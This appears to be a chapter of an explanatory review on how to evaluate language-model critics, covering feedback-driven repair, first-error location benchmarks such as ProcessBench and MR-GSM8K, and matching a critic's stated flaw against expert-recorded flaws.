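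*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied failed repairs under nearly ideal conditions. Whenever a solver got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter masked any mention of the final answer in the feedback. The solver could try again up to ten times. All the solvers, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the good feedback.

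The researchers then had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still had wrong after the last attempt. Depending on the dataset and model version, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to the solver failing to incorporate clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. Human labels matched o4-mini's in 96% of the cases checked. These percentages cover only the problems that remained wrong, so they do not measure how often good feedback fails in general. But they show that a correction can fail even when the critique is good.

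### A separate model makes the correction

Several projects from 2025 onwards use one model to write the critique and another to revise the solution. The critic's private reasoning then cannot repair the answer, because the reviser receives only what the critic wrote. In Xie, Chen and colleagues' *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reviser is a fixed code generator, and unit tests check whether the new program works.

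A critic's verdicts and the usefulness of its critiques can improve separately. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a critic, the F1 score of its verdicts on a set of programming contest problems rose from 61.2 to 68.6, but the share of programs that passed after revision stayed at 8.4%. The pass rate didn't change because revisions fixed more wrong programs (3.5% of all programs, up from 2.3%) but also broke more right ones (3.0%, up from 1.8%). When the researchers then rewarded the critic for successful revisions, the pass rate rose to 11.8%, while F1 barely changed (69.1).

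*RefCritic*, by a different group (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), also found that more accurate verdicts did not lead to much better revisions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but success after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The researchers found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, and that its advice was vague. The reviser was also weak, solving only 14.4% of the problems unaided, but better critiques could still help it. After further training that included a reward for successful revisions, the critic raised the same reviser's success rate to 21.2%.

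The reward in *RefCritic* is also a usable scoring rule. For a flawed solution that the critic rejects, the reviser writes *m* new solutions *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>m</sub>, and the critique scores the share that match the correct answer *a*:

$$R_r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}[y_i = a].$$

In all other cases *R*<sub>r</sub> is zero, and the verdict has a separate reward. Averaging over several revisions (eight in this case) makes a lucky repair count for less. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) estimates a critique's usefulness from five revisions, which its authors say may be too few. *Critique-RL* (2025) also keeps a direct reward for the verdict alongside the one for revisions.

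#### What the reviser could have done alone

The reviser in these set-ups also sees the problem and the original solution, so it can ignore the critique and find the answer itself. Testing for this requires a control in which the same reviser works without the critique. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran such a control in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping cause and effect, and write feedback about each error. Two revisers then tried to improve the answers.

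| Reviser | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 9.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9% | 42.7% | 35.2 points |

The stronger reviser would have fixed most of the errors without feedback, so its near-perfect success rate in the first column overstates how much the feedback helped. The correction for luck from the previous section applies here, with *R* as the success rate with feedback and *F* as the rate without it. If feedback never prevents a repair that the reviser would have made alone, it led to a successful repair in 68% of the cases that Gemini would have failed (0.093/0.137) and 61% of those that Qwen would have failed (0.352/0.573). By this measure, the feedback was about equally useful to both revisers, even though their raw success rates and gains differ.

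#### Leaked answers and missing answer keys

A critique can also help by containing the answer. A critic that solves the pencil problem itself and writes "step 2 is wrong, the total should be 56" could get credit if the reviser simply adopts that total. *Feedback Friction* masks final answers for this reason, and *RefCritic* filtered out training critiques that risked leaking the solution. Even when the final number is masked, a critic can still supply all the steps before it.

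Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to requires knowing whether the correction is right. Without an answer key or tests, someone has to judge the revised answer, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a strong model did this badly. They looked at pairs of revisions, one made with feedback and one without, in which only the one made with feedback fixed the planted error. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the fixed version in 81% of these pairs when Qwen was the reviser, but in only 55% when Gemini 3 Flash was.

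Specific tests can tie a repair to the stated flaw more closely than a final answer does. In an example from *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a model critiquing a web page reported that a poll showed its results too early and lacked an identifier needed to record votes. A second model fixed both faults, and the two affected checks went from fail to pass. A reviser that ignored the critique could have passed them only by finding the same faults itself.

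### Requiring the right step as well

The *RealCritic* researchers also judged critiques by both the correction and where the critic had placed the error. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that named the same faulty step as the human annotator in a problem about handshakes, but misunderstood the mistake and "corrected" the answer to 22 instead of 12. In another case, a critic reached the right answer after blaming a different step from the annotator's, although the researchers thought the annotator's choice was debatable.

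Their stricter score requires a critique to give a valid correction and to place the error within one step of where the annotator did. Qwen2.5-72B averages 41 out of 100 on it for ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. The *RefCritic* paper reports an average of 60 for the same model when it only had to locate the step. The two papers used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. The gap is about 6 points on grade-school problems (75 against 69) and about 32 on the hardest set (52 against 20), possibly because a critic can find the error in a hard problem and still be unable to solve it.

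## Asking the critic to locate the faulty step

The step number can also serve as a test by itself. It is the easiest check on a critic's reasons, because a program can compare the number with the one in the benchmark, and nobody has to write a correction or read an explanation. On the pencil problem, critic A names step 3 and passes. Critic B names step 2 and fails. Critic C also fails, because its complaint about style doesn't identify a step.

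### The odds of a lucky hit

A critic that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time. If it knows that an eight-step solution is flawed and picks a step at random, it finds the faulty step one time in eight.

Benchmarks mix flawed and sound solutions, so a guesser also has to decide how often to reject. Suppose it rejects a share *r* of all solutions without reading them, and the step it names in a flawed solution is the right one with probability *q*. It then handles a share *rq* of the flawed solutions correctly and a share 1 − *r* of the sound ones. A common score for such tests is the harmonic mean of these two shares. The guesser gets the most out of it by setting *r* to 1/(1 + √*q*), which gives

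$$H_{\max} = \frac{2q}{(1+\sqrt{q})^2}.$$

If only the verdict counts, *q* is 1 and the guesser can expect at most 0.50. If it must also identify the faulty step, and picks at random from eight, *q* is 1/8 and it can expect at most 0.14.

Asking for the faulty step protects less against guessing when errors cluster. A uniformly random pick is right one time in eight wherever the errors fall, but a critic that has learned where they tend to fall can do better. If a quarter of all first errors are in step 3, a critic that always names step 3 is right 25% of the time, and its maximum score rises to 0.22. Errors do cluster in practice, mostly towards the beginning. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a large proportion of first errors in Olympiad-level solutions, which averaged almost nine steps, came between the second and sixth.

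Short solutions also give less protection against lucky guesses. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains solutions in seven subjects. The chemistry and logic solutions average between five and six steps, so a random pick is right almost one time in five. The programs average 32 lines, each counted as a step, so a random pick is right much less often.

### ProcessBench

Zeng and his co-workers describe an earlier benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, in which models look for errors in 2,186 worked answers to five kinds of symbolic reasoning task. ProcessBench applies the same test to mathematics, using 3,400 solutions written by 12 open-weight models to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Models divide their solutions into steps inconsistently, so another model was used to divide them again. The critic returns the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or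 −1 if it finds no error.

The pencil solution shows why the benchmark's task is to find only the earliest error. Step 4 correctly subtracts 5 from 18, but the 18 is already wrong. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call step 4 an error, but step 3 is wrong either way.

ProcessBench scores come from two accuracies. *A*<sub>f</sub> is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the labelled step, and *A*<sub>s</sub> is the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1. The final score is their harmonic mean, which Zheng and colleagues call F1:

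$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_f\,A_s}{A_f + A_s}.$$

The ProcessBench score has the same form as Balanced F1, but rejecting a flawed answer counts only if the critic names the right step. The critic from the first section, which rejected 90% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones, has a Balanced F1 of 0.79. If it named the right step in only 50% of the flawed answers, its ProcessBench score would be 0.58.

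Step labels also identify faulty working in solutions that reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with correct final answers, and in 52% of such solutions for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

#### Scores then and now

The original scores date from December 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 out of 100, and the early open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5. The small reasoning model o1-mini already averaged 87.9, which left little room to distinguish between later, stronger models.

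More recent work uses ProcessBench to compare process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one with 14 billion parameters that scored 67.5, above GPT-4o but well below o1-mini. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports the same F1. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends testing of process reward models to logic, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science.

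These models show that a critic can locate errors without giving reasons. The method in the 2026 paper estimates the probability that the solution is still valid after each step, and reports the first step where the estimate falls below 0.5, without explaining what is wrong. Rahman and colleagues trained one version of their model to label steps and another to also explain each label. The version without explanations scored slightly higher, 67.5 against 65.7.

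They also found the answer comparison described earlier at the level of individual steps. One of their training sets was labelled by a model that had seen the correct final answer. They report that this model tended to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. Labels made without the answer, by majority vote over 16 separate readings, produced a slightly better critic (67.5 against 66.4). The difference is small, but it suggests that even a critic asked about individual steps may judge them by whether the final answer is correct.

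### From the verdict to the step to the explanation

Other benchmarks require a verdict, the faulty step and an explanation, and score them in that order. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses grade-school math problems, including variants that require a program or that give the answer and hide one of the inputs. A small math model wrote 2,999 solutions, about half of them flawed. Annotators recorded whether each solution was sound and, if not, where it first went wrong and why.

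The critic's explanation counts only if it has rejected a flawed solution and named the right step. This produces three measures, which the researchers combine into one score. The verdict measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here *TP* counts the sound solutions that the critic accepts and *TN* the flawed ones it rejects, while *FP* counts flawed solutions accepted and *FN* sound ones rejected. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for random ones, and the researchers set it to 0 for a critic that always gives the same verdict. The other two measures are shares of all flawed solutions: *A*<sub>step</sub> is the share where the critic names the right step, and *A*<sub>reason</sub> is the share where it also explains the error correctly. The combined score is

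$$\text{MR-Score} = 0.2\,\max(0,\mathrm{MCC}) + 0.3\,A_{\text{step}} + 0.5\,A_{\text{reason}}.$$

These weights reproduce the published scores. For GPT-4 Turbo, 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 gives 50.5. The researchers chose the weights to spread the models' scores apart, so the weights don't reflect an independent judgment of how much each part matters. Still, they penalize wrong reasons heavily. A critic with perfect verdicts that never found the right step would score 20 out of 100, and one that also always found the step but never explained the error would score 50.

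The separate measures are more informative than the total. The models in this table date from 2024, and their prompts included no worked examples.

| | Phi-3 (3.8B) | GPT-4 Turbo | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 88.7% | 30.5% | 10.7% |
| Detection rate | 98.5% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| Flawed solutions with the right step named | 32.9% | 48.8% | 68.3% |
| Flawed solutions with the right step and explanation | 18.0% | 46.3% | 65.7% |

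Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, has the highest detection rate because it rejects almost everything. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts look much better, but half of its correct rejections get the faulty step or the explanation wrong. Even o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, makes one of these mistakes in about a third of its correct rejections.

The correction for luck would not have revealed this. Applying it to the detection and false alarm rates gives an estimate that Phi-3 found the flaw in 87% of flawed solutions, GPT-4 Turbo in 88% and o1-preview in 96%. The models named the right step far less often than that. They may have been comparing final answers, or they may have found the flaw but disagreed with the annotators about which step contained it.

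#### When the prompt changes the verdict

An experiment with the prompt suggests that many of the rejections had little basis. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the MR-GSM8K prompt, two with sound solutions and one with a flawed solution, most models accepted more solutions. Claude 3 Sonnet's detection rate fell from 89.8% to 44.8%, and its false alarm rate from 64.9% to 11.6%. But the share of flawed solutions that it explained correctly fell only from 19.9% to 15.6%.

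The examples halved this critic's detections but reduced its correct explanations by only about a fifth. Most of the rejections that disappeared must have failed to identify the faulty step and explain the flaw correctly. A verdict-only score would have shown a large drop in how often the critic caught flaws, when the critic had mainly become less willing to reject.

#### Telling the critic that the solution is wrong

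*MR-Ben* reports a different experiment that removes the verdict from the task. It compares how models did on 100 flawed solutions from each subject, with and without being told that the solutions were wrong.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step, not told | 15.5% | 14.5% | 40.9% |
| Right step, told | 26.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Right step and explanation, not told | 6.6% | 9.1% | 37.9% |
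| Right step and explanation, told | 11.9% | 25.7% | 38.0% |

Knowing the verdict helped both Llama models a lot. They had probably accepted many solutions whose errors they could find once they knew to look. Knowing the verdict made almost no difference for GPT-4 Turbo. The model still failed to locate the error in more than half of the solutions, so it had trouble finding the flaw rather than deciding whether there was one. A benchmark that scored only verdicts would not have measured this difficulty.

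### The right step with the wrong explanation

A critic can name the right step and still misidentify the error. Suppose critic D rejects the pencil solution and writes, "Step 3 is wrong. The office's 20 pencils should be shared out as well, so each class gets 96 ÷ 4 = 24." D gets full credit for locating the faulty step, but a pupil who followed this advice would replace one wrong number with another and leave the division of 76 by 4 unchecked.

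How often a critic finds the faulty step but explains the error wrongly depends heavily on the model. On MR-GSM8K, o1-preview correctly explained 96% of the errors it located and GPT-4 Turbo 95%, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5 and 55% for Phi-3. The pattern was similar in the *MR-Ben* experiment, where, without the hint, GPT-4 Turbo correctly explained 93% of the errors it located and Llama 3 8B explained 43%. For the stronger models, at least on these problems, checking only the step is therefore nearly as good as checking the explanation, but for weak models it can credit about twice as many critiques as it should.

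Luck may account for many of Phi-3's false hits. It rejected 80.5% of the flawed solutions without giving both the correct step and a correct explanation. In 18.5% of those cases, it named the right step without correctly explaining the error. Random picking would find the right step about 12% of the time in solutions averaging eight steps, so Phi-3 did somewhat better than chance, about as well as a guesser with a rough idea of where errors occur.

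GPT-4 Turbo's failures look different. Among its rejections that didn't get both the step and the explanation right, only 5% named the right step, which is worse than random picking. GPT-4 Turbo probably chose steps based on a specific diagnosis, which was either mistaken or placed the error in a different step than the annotators did.

Scoring by location can also fail a critic that understands the flaw. Critic E writes, "Step 4 is wrong because each class should start with 19 pencils, not 18." E has found the real mistake but named the step that uses the wrong number, not the step that produced it. E gets no credit under a strict location score, and MR-GSM8K does not grade the explanation when the critic names the wrong step. The share of errors that critics explain correctly could therefore be higher than MR-GSM8K scores suggest.

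### Which error counts

People often disagree about which step in a solution is the first wrong one. ProcessBench used annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, and they hesitated so often over the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the critics being tested do not get. At least three annotators had to agree on the label for each solution. If the first three didn't, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and dropped the solution if there was still no agreement. They discarded about 30% of the solutions this way.

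Even among the solutions that remained, agreement was much harder to reach on flawed ones:

| Problem set | First three annotators agreed: sound solutions | First three annotators agreed: flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competition) | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 80.1% | 47.8% |

Some critics marked wrong may therefore have given a defensible location for the error. Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the benchmark less ambiguous than the proofs and solutions that critics evaluate in practice.

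The benchmarks also define the error differently. ProcessBench counts the earliest error of any kind, including a missing condition or justification. MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben count the first step that makes the correct answer unreachable, and treat harmless steps as neutral. These two benchmarks also label a solution flawed if it reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, but their definition fits such solutions poorly because no step made the correct answer unreachable.

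These definitions can identify different steps as the first error. Suppose step 1 of the pencil solution said "96 pens bought" instead of "96 pencils bought". An annotator who applied the ProcessBench rule strictly would mark step 1, but under the MR-GSM8K rule the first error would still be the division in step 3. If the label were step 1, a critic that noticed only the word "pens" would get full credit, while one that explained the division error and ignored the wrong word would get none.

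#### Fatal and recoverable errors

Kong and colleagues rejected first-error labels for VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics of proofs. They argue that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the error that invalidates them. Their annotators instead read the whole proof and separate fatal errors, which break the overall argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or an extra line of justification would fix.

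One of their examples is a proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 defines a vector pointing to one side of the curve but then uses a formula for a vector pointing to the other. This sign error is fixable. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is the shortest curve because any shortest curve would have to be a circle, without first showing that a shortest curve exists. With a first-error label, the correct answer would be step 5, and a critic that named it would get full marks even if it missed the reason the proof fails.

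The annotators record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. They do not have to label later errors, because the argument has failed by then. This avoids much of the ambiguity that led ProcessBench to stop at the first error, but annotators must judge how serious each error is. When they are unsure, the case goes to further discussion.

The verdicts also don't fully reflect this distinction. Kong and colleagues write that a recoverable error does not necessarily invalidate a proof, but under their grading instructions a proof is correct only if it has neither kind of error. A critic that mentions a small sign slip and accepts the proof as basically sound would therefore give the wrong verdict, even though it judged the slip as the annotators did.

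Step labels are especially useful in open-ended mathematics, where a problem may have no final answer to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with step-level labels for open-ended problems at the frontier of the subject. But a step number alone is a weaker check in proofs like these, because one step can contain a long argument with several claims. Critics in VerifierBench report the number of the first wrong step, but the benchmark discards it before grading. A grader model instead reads the explanation and accepts a stated flaw only if it is in the right step, gives materially the same reason as the annotators and has support in the text of the proof. This can catch a critic like D, but it loses the main advantage of step location, which is that a program can score it without reading the critique.

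## Comparing the stated flaw with one that experts found

A benchmark can also check the content of the critic's explanation. An expert records the flaw in an answer, the critic reads the answer and states a flaw, and a grader decides whether the two flaws are the same. For the pencil problem, the expert might record "76 ÷ 4 is 19, not 18". Critics A and D both named step 3, but only A's explanation matches the record, since D blamed the office's share of the pencils.

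### The intended critique

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues used an early version of this method to check their main finding, that people reported more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques. Each assisted person saw eight critiques and could adopt any of them with a click, so some of the extra flaws might have been false complaints that sounded plausible.

The writers of the misleading summaries had each planted a flaw that was hard to detect, so they knew what a careful reader should find. The researchers asked them to write the "intended" critique, usually one per summary. The writers then read the critiques that other people had submitted and judged whether each was valid and whether any covered the planted flaw.

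| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% (±5) | 45% (±5) |
| Share of submitted critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The model's critiques helped people find two-thirds more of the planted flaws (more than the 50% given in the paper's introduction). The share of valid critiques hardly fell, so most of the extra critiques were valid. Even with this help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. People could discard the model's bad suggestions, so these figures don't show how accurate its critiques were on their own.

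At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Contractors then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a critique included the bug. These raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. This is much of the method's appeal, since comparing two descriptions is easier than working out whether an obscure claim about a program is true.

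### The five FindTheFlaws datasets

Research on scalable oversight has mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict and paid much less attention to whether they find the real problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *FindTheFlaws* and assembled five datasets to help address it.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 corrupted solutions written by experts | The researchers, who revised them by hand |
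| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes on questions chosen to be hard for it | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both of two opposite answers | Two or three experts per sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | 20 specialists, 17 of them with doctorates |
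| Python650 | 648 programming contest problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs that it later failed to notice | Test cases and two programmers per problem |

One question in Modified TheoremQA asks whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation *a* ∗ *b* = *a* + *b* + 3, which they do. The corrupted solution reaches the wrong answer because, when it checks whether (*a* ∗ *b*) ∗ *c* equals *a* ∗ (*b* ∗ *c*), it adds the extra 3 twice on one side but only once on the other. A critic that rejected this solution by claiming that the group has no identity element would reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, since −3 is the identity.

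The checks were stricter in some datasets than in others. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, and the researchers set aside 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer. In CELS, a sentence counts as flawed only if at least two experts objected to it, and the tests exclude sentences with only one objection. The specialists for GPQA Diamond Plus were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, but to keep the first error unambiguous. They changed GPT-4's draft in 165 of 198 cases.

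Most of the datasets have two tasks. In the match task, the critic labels a solution "correct" or "flawed", and a program compares this verdict with the recorded one. The error-grading task uses only flawed solutions. A grader model reads the critic's explanation alongside the expert's and marks them "equivalent" or "different". The paper calls this grader Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives the identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one of the critics tested.

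For GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, the expert's record gives only the location of the first error. Error-grading on these two datasets is therefore close to the step-location tests in the previous section, and a critic like D might pass. The records for the medical data describe what is wrong, so they allow a fuller comparison.

### Similar verdict scores, different explanations

Three models, all now old, had almost the same verdict score on GPQA Diamond Plus but differed widely in error-grading. The F1 scores treat sound solutions as the positive class.

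| | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict F1 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Detection rate | 74.9% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| False alarm rate | 34.1% | 44.5% | 41.9% |
| Flawed solutions with the first error identified | 41.0% | 61.8% | 65.4% |

Recchia and colleagues conclude that recognising a flawed solution and identifying its flaw are distinct abilities. The table supports this, but it also reveals a difference in verdicts that the F1 score doesn't show. GPT-4o rejected far fewer flawed solutions than the other two models, but made up for it with fewer false alarms. If it had explained its correct rejections as well as Claude 3.7 did, it would have identified the first error in about 53% of flawed solutions. So about half of the 24-point gap between these two models comes from GPT-4o accepting more flawed solutions, and the other half from its worse explanations.

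Dividing the last row by the detection rate gives the largest possible share of correct rejections that also identified the expert's error. This is 55% for GPT-4o, 65% for o3-mini and 71% for Claude 3.7, so at least 29% to 45% of correct rejections, depending on the model, did not match the expert's record. The correction for luck would have missed most of these cases. With that correction, the estimated share of flawed solutions in which the model found the flaw is 62% for GPT-4o, 92% for o3-mini and 86% for Claude 3.7. If the error-grading is right, each of these estimates is more than 20 points too high.

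Some of the mismatches are probably reasonable disagreements about where the first error is. To estimate how many, the researchers gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's only 73.8% of the time. Claude 3.7's 65.4% looks much better when compared with that practical maximum than with 100%.

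The conference version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), adds newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best verdict F1 on this dataset rose to 0.80, but the best error-grading score rose only to 69.1%.

The gap between verdicts and explanations also depends on the subject. CELS has experts' comments on single sentences, and its grader must mark an explanation "different" if the critic got the verdict on that sentence wrong. These are the results for Claude 3.7:

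| | Flawed sentences rejected | Rejected for the expert's reason | Share of rejections with a matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 85.6% | 81.9% | 96% |
| Surgery | 83.1% | 81.5% | 98% |
| Lojban | 91.8% | 62.4% | 68% |

When Claude 3.7 rejected a flawed sentence in law or surgery, its reason almost always matched the expert's. This may be because a single sentence contains few other things to criticize. In Lojban, about a third of its correct rejections gave a different reason from the expert's, although its detection rate was the highest of the three domains. Models are probably trained on much less Lojban than law or medicine, and a critic with no knowledge of the grammar can still flag an explanation of it as doubtful.

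### Faulty arguments for correct verdicts

Python650 includes two arguments by GPT-4 about each program, one that the program works and one that it doesn't, so one of the two always reaches the correct verdict. Two programmers judged each program, then read both arguments and commented on any mistakes or misleading statements. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments with a correct verdict.

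That is half of them, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 reached correct verdicts for wrong reasons on its own. The researchers had selected the buggy programs because GPT-4 failed to notice their bugs. To get an argument against each one, they used another prompt that told GPT-4 the program had a bug and asked it to point out the bug. GPT-4 was therefore arguing for a verdict it had been given, after reaching the opposite one itself. The result is better evidence of how easily a model produces a faulty explanation for a verdict it has to support.

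Some comments were also mild. One program prints the heights of the three tallest mountains but skips a height if it equals the previous one. In its argument, GPT-4 correctly blamed the check for duplicates, but a programmer called the argument only "somewhat correct" and asked for more detail.

The researchers turned 314 of the faulty arguments into a test. The critic sees the problem, the program and an argument that reaches the correct verdict, and has to say what is wrong with the argument. A similar test uses arguments that reach the wrong verdict. In both tests, the human baseline is how often one programmer's comments matched another's.

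| | Fault found when the verdict was wrong | Fault found when the verdict was right |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 59.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.6% | 19.0% |
| o3-mini | 59.9% | 23.6% |
| Best model in the 2026 version | 76.8% | 40.1% |

Recchia and colleagues offer two explanations for the 26.4%. First, these faults may be hard to see. When they looked at common failures, they found that models and programmers often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the correct conclusion, perhaps because readers who see a wrong conclusion know to look for an earlier error. Second, the task may be ambiguous. Skilled programmers may disagree about whether an argument has a fault at all, or about which of its weaknesses counts as the fault, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone missed something.

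It is hard to choose between these readings because of how the researchers built the baseline. For most of the arguments, only one of the two programmers had found a fault. The researchers used that programmer's comment as the reference flaw and the other's comments as the human attempt at finding it. Most of the attempts therefore came from someone who had seen nothing wrong and could not have matched the reference. The programmer who found nothing might have overlooked a real error, or the one who objected might have been too picky.

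The 26.4% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the success rate of a careful expert who knows that an argument contains a fault. Ambiguity doesn't cap performance at that level either, since a later model matched 40.1% of the references. For every model, the figures drop sharply from the first column to the second, which fits the idea that a correct verdict makes a bad explanation harder to notice. But the drop could also occur because the references in the second column are less clear-cut.

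### How strict a match must be

Two descriptions of an error are rarely identical, so the grader needs a rule for deciding when they are close enough. The *FindTheFlaws* prompt requires both explanations to mention the same errors explicitly. The grader must also compare the locations and must not fill in anything the critic left unsaid.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use a different rule. One of their benchmarks has 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, with 24 errors taken from the reports of expert referees. A critic returns a list of errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compares each one with the referees' list in two stages:

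1. The grader reduces the reference flaw to its "concrete essence", a single sentence that names the specific defect. This might be a missing condition, an object that doesn't exist, or a claim proved for almost every case but used for every case.
2. It accepts the critic's stated flaw only if the critic found that same defect. It isn't enough to have been "suspicious of the right region".

The first stage reduces a referee's comment to the defect itself. This is useful because the comment may also include background and consequences, and a critic could repeat much of that without identifying the defect. It also makes it easier to accept a critic that describes the same defect in other words. The researchers checked eight of the matches the grader had accepted and agreed with six, but this doesn't settle how far to trust such graders.

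Another of their benchmarks, made up of 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error, needs a looser rule because the reference gives only a location, such as "Lemma 4.1". The grader accepts any stated flaw in the named result or its proof. Barkallah and colleagues admit that this can credit the wrong error. For example, if the reference is Theorem 1, a critic that objects to one proposition in its proof gets credit even when the real mistake is in another. They also tried a strict version that accepts only the named result itself, but they prefer the looser one.

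Applied to the pencil problem, the rules would probably give these results:

| Stated flaw | Same location | Same error, stated explicitly at the same location | Same essence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "76 ÷ 4 is 19." | Match | Match | Match |
| "Something is wrong in step 3." | Match | No match | No match |
| D: "Step 3 should share out the office's pencils too." | Match | No match | No match |
| E: "Step 4 is wrong because each class should start with 19 pencils." | No match | No match | Match |

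Matching by location gives credit for pointing to the right place. The *FindTheFlaws* rule also requires the right diagnosis, but it can fail a critic like E, who understands the flaw but gives the wrong step number. Matching by essence credits E but leaves more to the grader's judgment.

### Critiques that list many flaws

So far each critic has stated one flaw. Suppose critic F objects to all five steps of the pencil solution. It correctly says in the third step that 76 ÷ 4 is 19, but its corrections to the other four steps are false. Only one of its five stated flaws is real, and that is the only flaw in the reference.

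The 2024 CriticBench applies precision and recall to whole answers, but they can also be applied to the individual flaws in a list. Critic F states five flaws, one of which matches the only flaw in the reference, so its precision is 20% and its recall is 100%. Critic A's recall is also 100%, so a benchmark that reports only recall gives A and F the same score. A pupil using F's critique would have to check five complaints to find the one that matters, which is about as much work as checking the solution without a critic.

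A critic that lists many objections can also earn credit by luck. If a solution has *n* steps, one of them faulty, and a critic objects to *k* steps at random, the chance that it includes the faulty one is *k*/*n*. With eight steps, a critic has a 12.5% chance of including it with one objection and a 50% chance with four. The expected precision is (*k*/*n*)/*k* = 1/*n*, or 12.5% in this example, however many objections the critic makes. So a guesser can raise its recall by objecting to more steps, but not its precision. Requiring a matching explanation makes lucky hits rarer, but a critic that makes more claims is still more likely to get one.

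McAleese and colleagues saw this trade-off in practice. Longer critiques were more likely to include the planted bug, and also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers had contractors rate these problems separately, and they controlled the balance when choosing which critique to show. Their search procedure generates several candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

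$$r + \lambda h,$$

where *r* is the quality score from a reward model, *h* is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and λ sets how much length is worth. A larger λ favours critiques that cover more points, including more false ones.

Several recent benchmarks report only recall. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in research papers and counts how many of them an AI reviewer explains correctly. Two of the systems it tests write 5 to 10 comments per paper, and comments that match no planted error don't lower the score. The paper raises the opposite concern, that recall may undervalue a reviewer whose other comments are useful.

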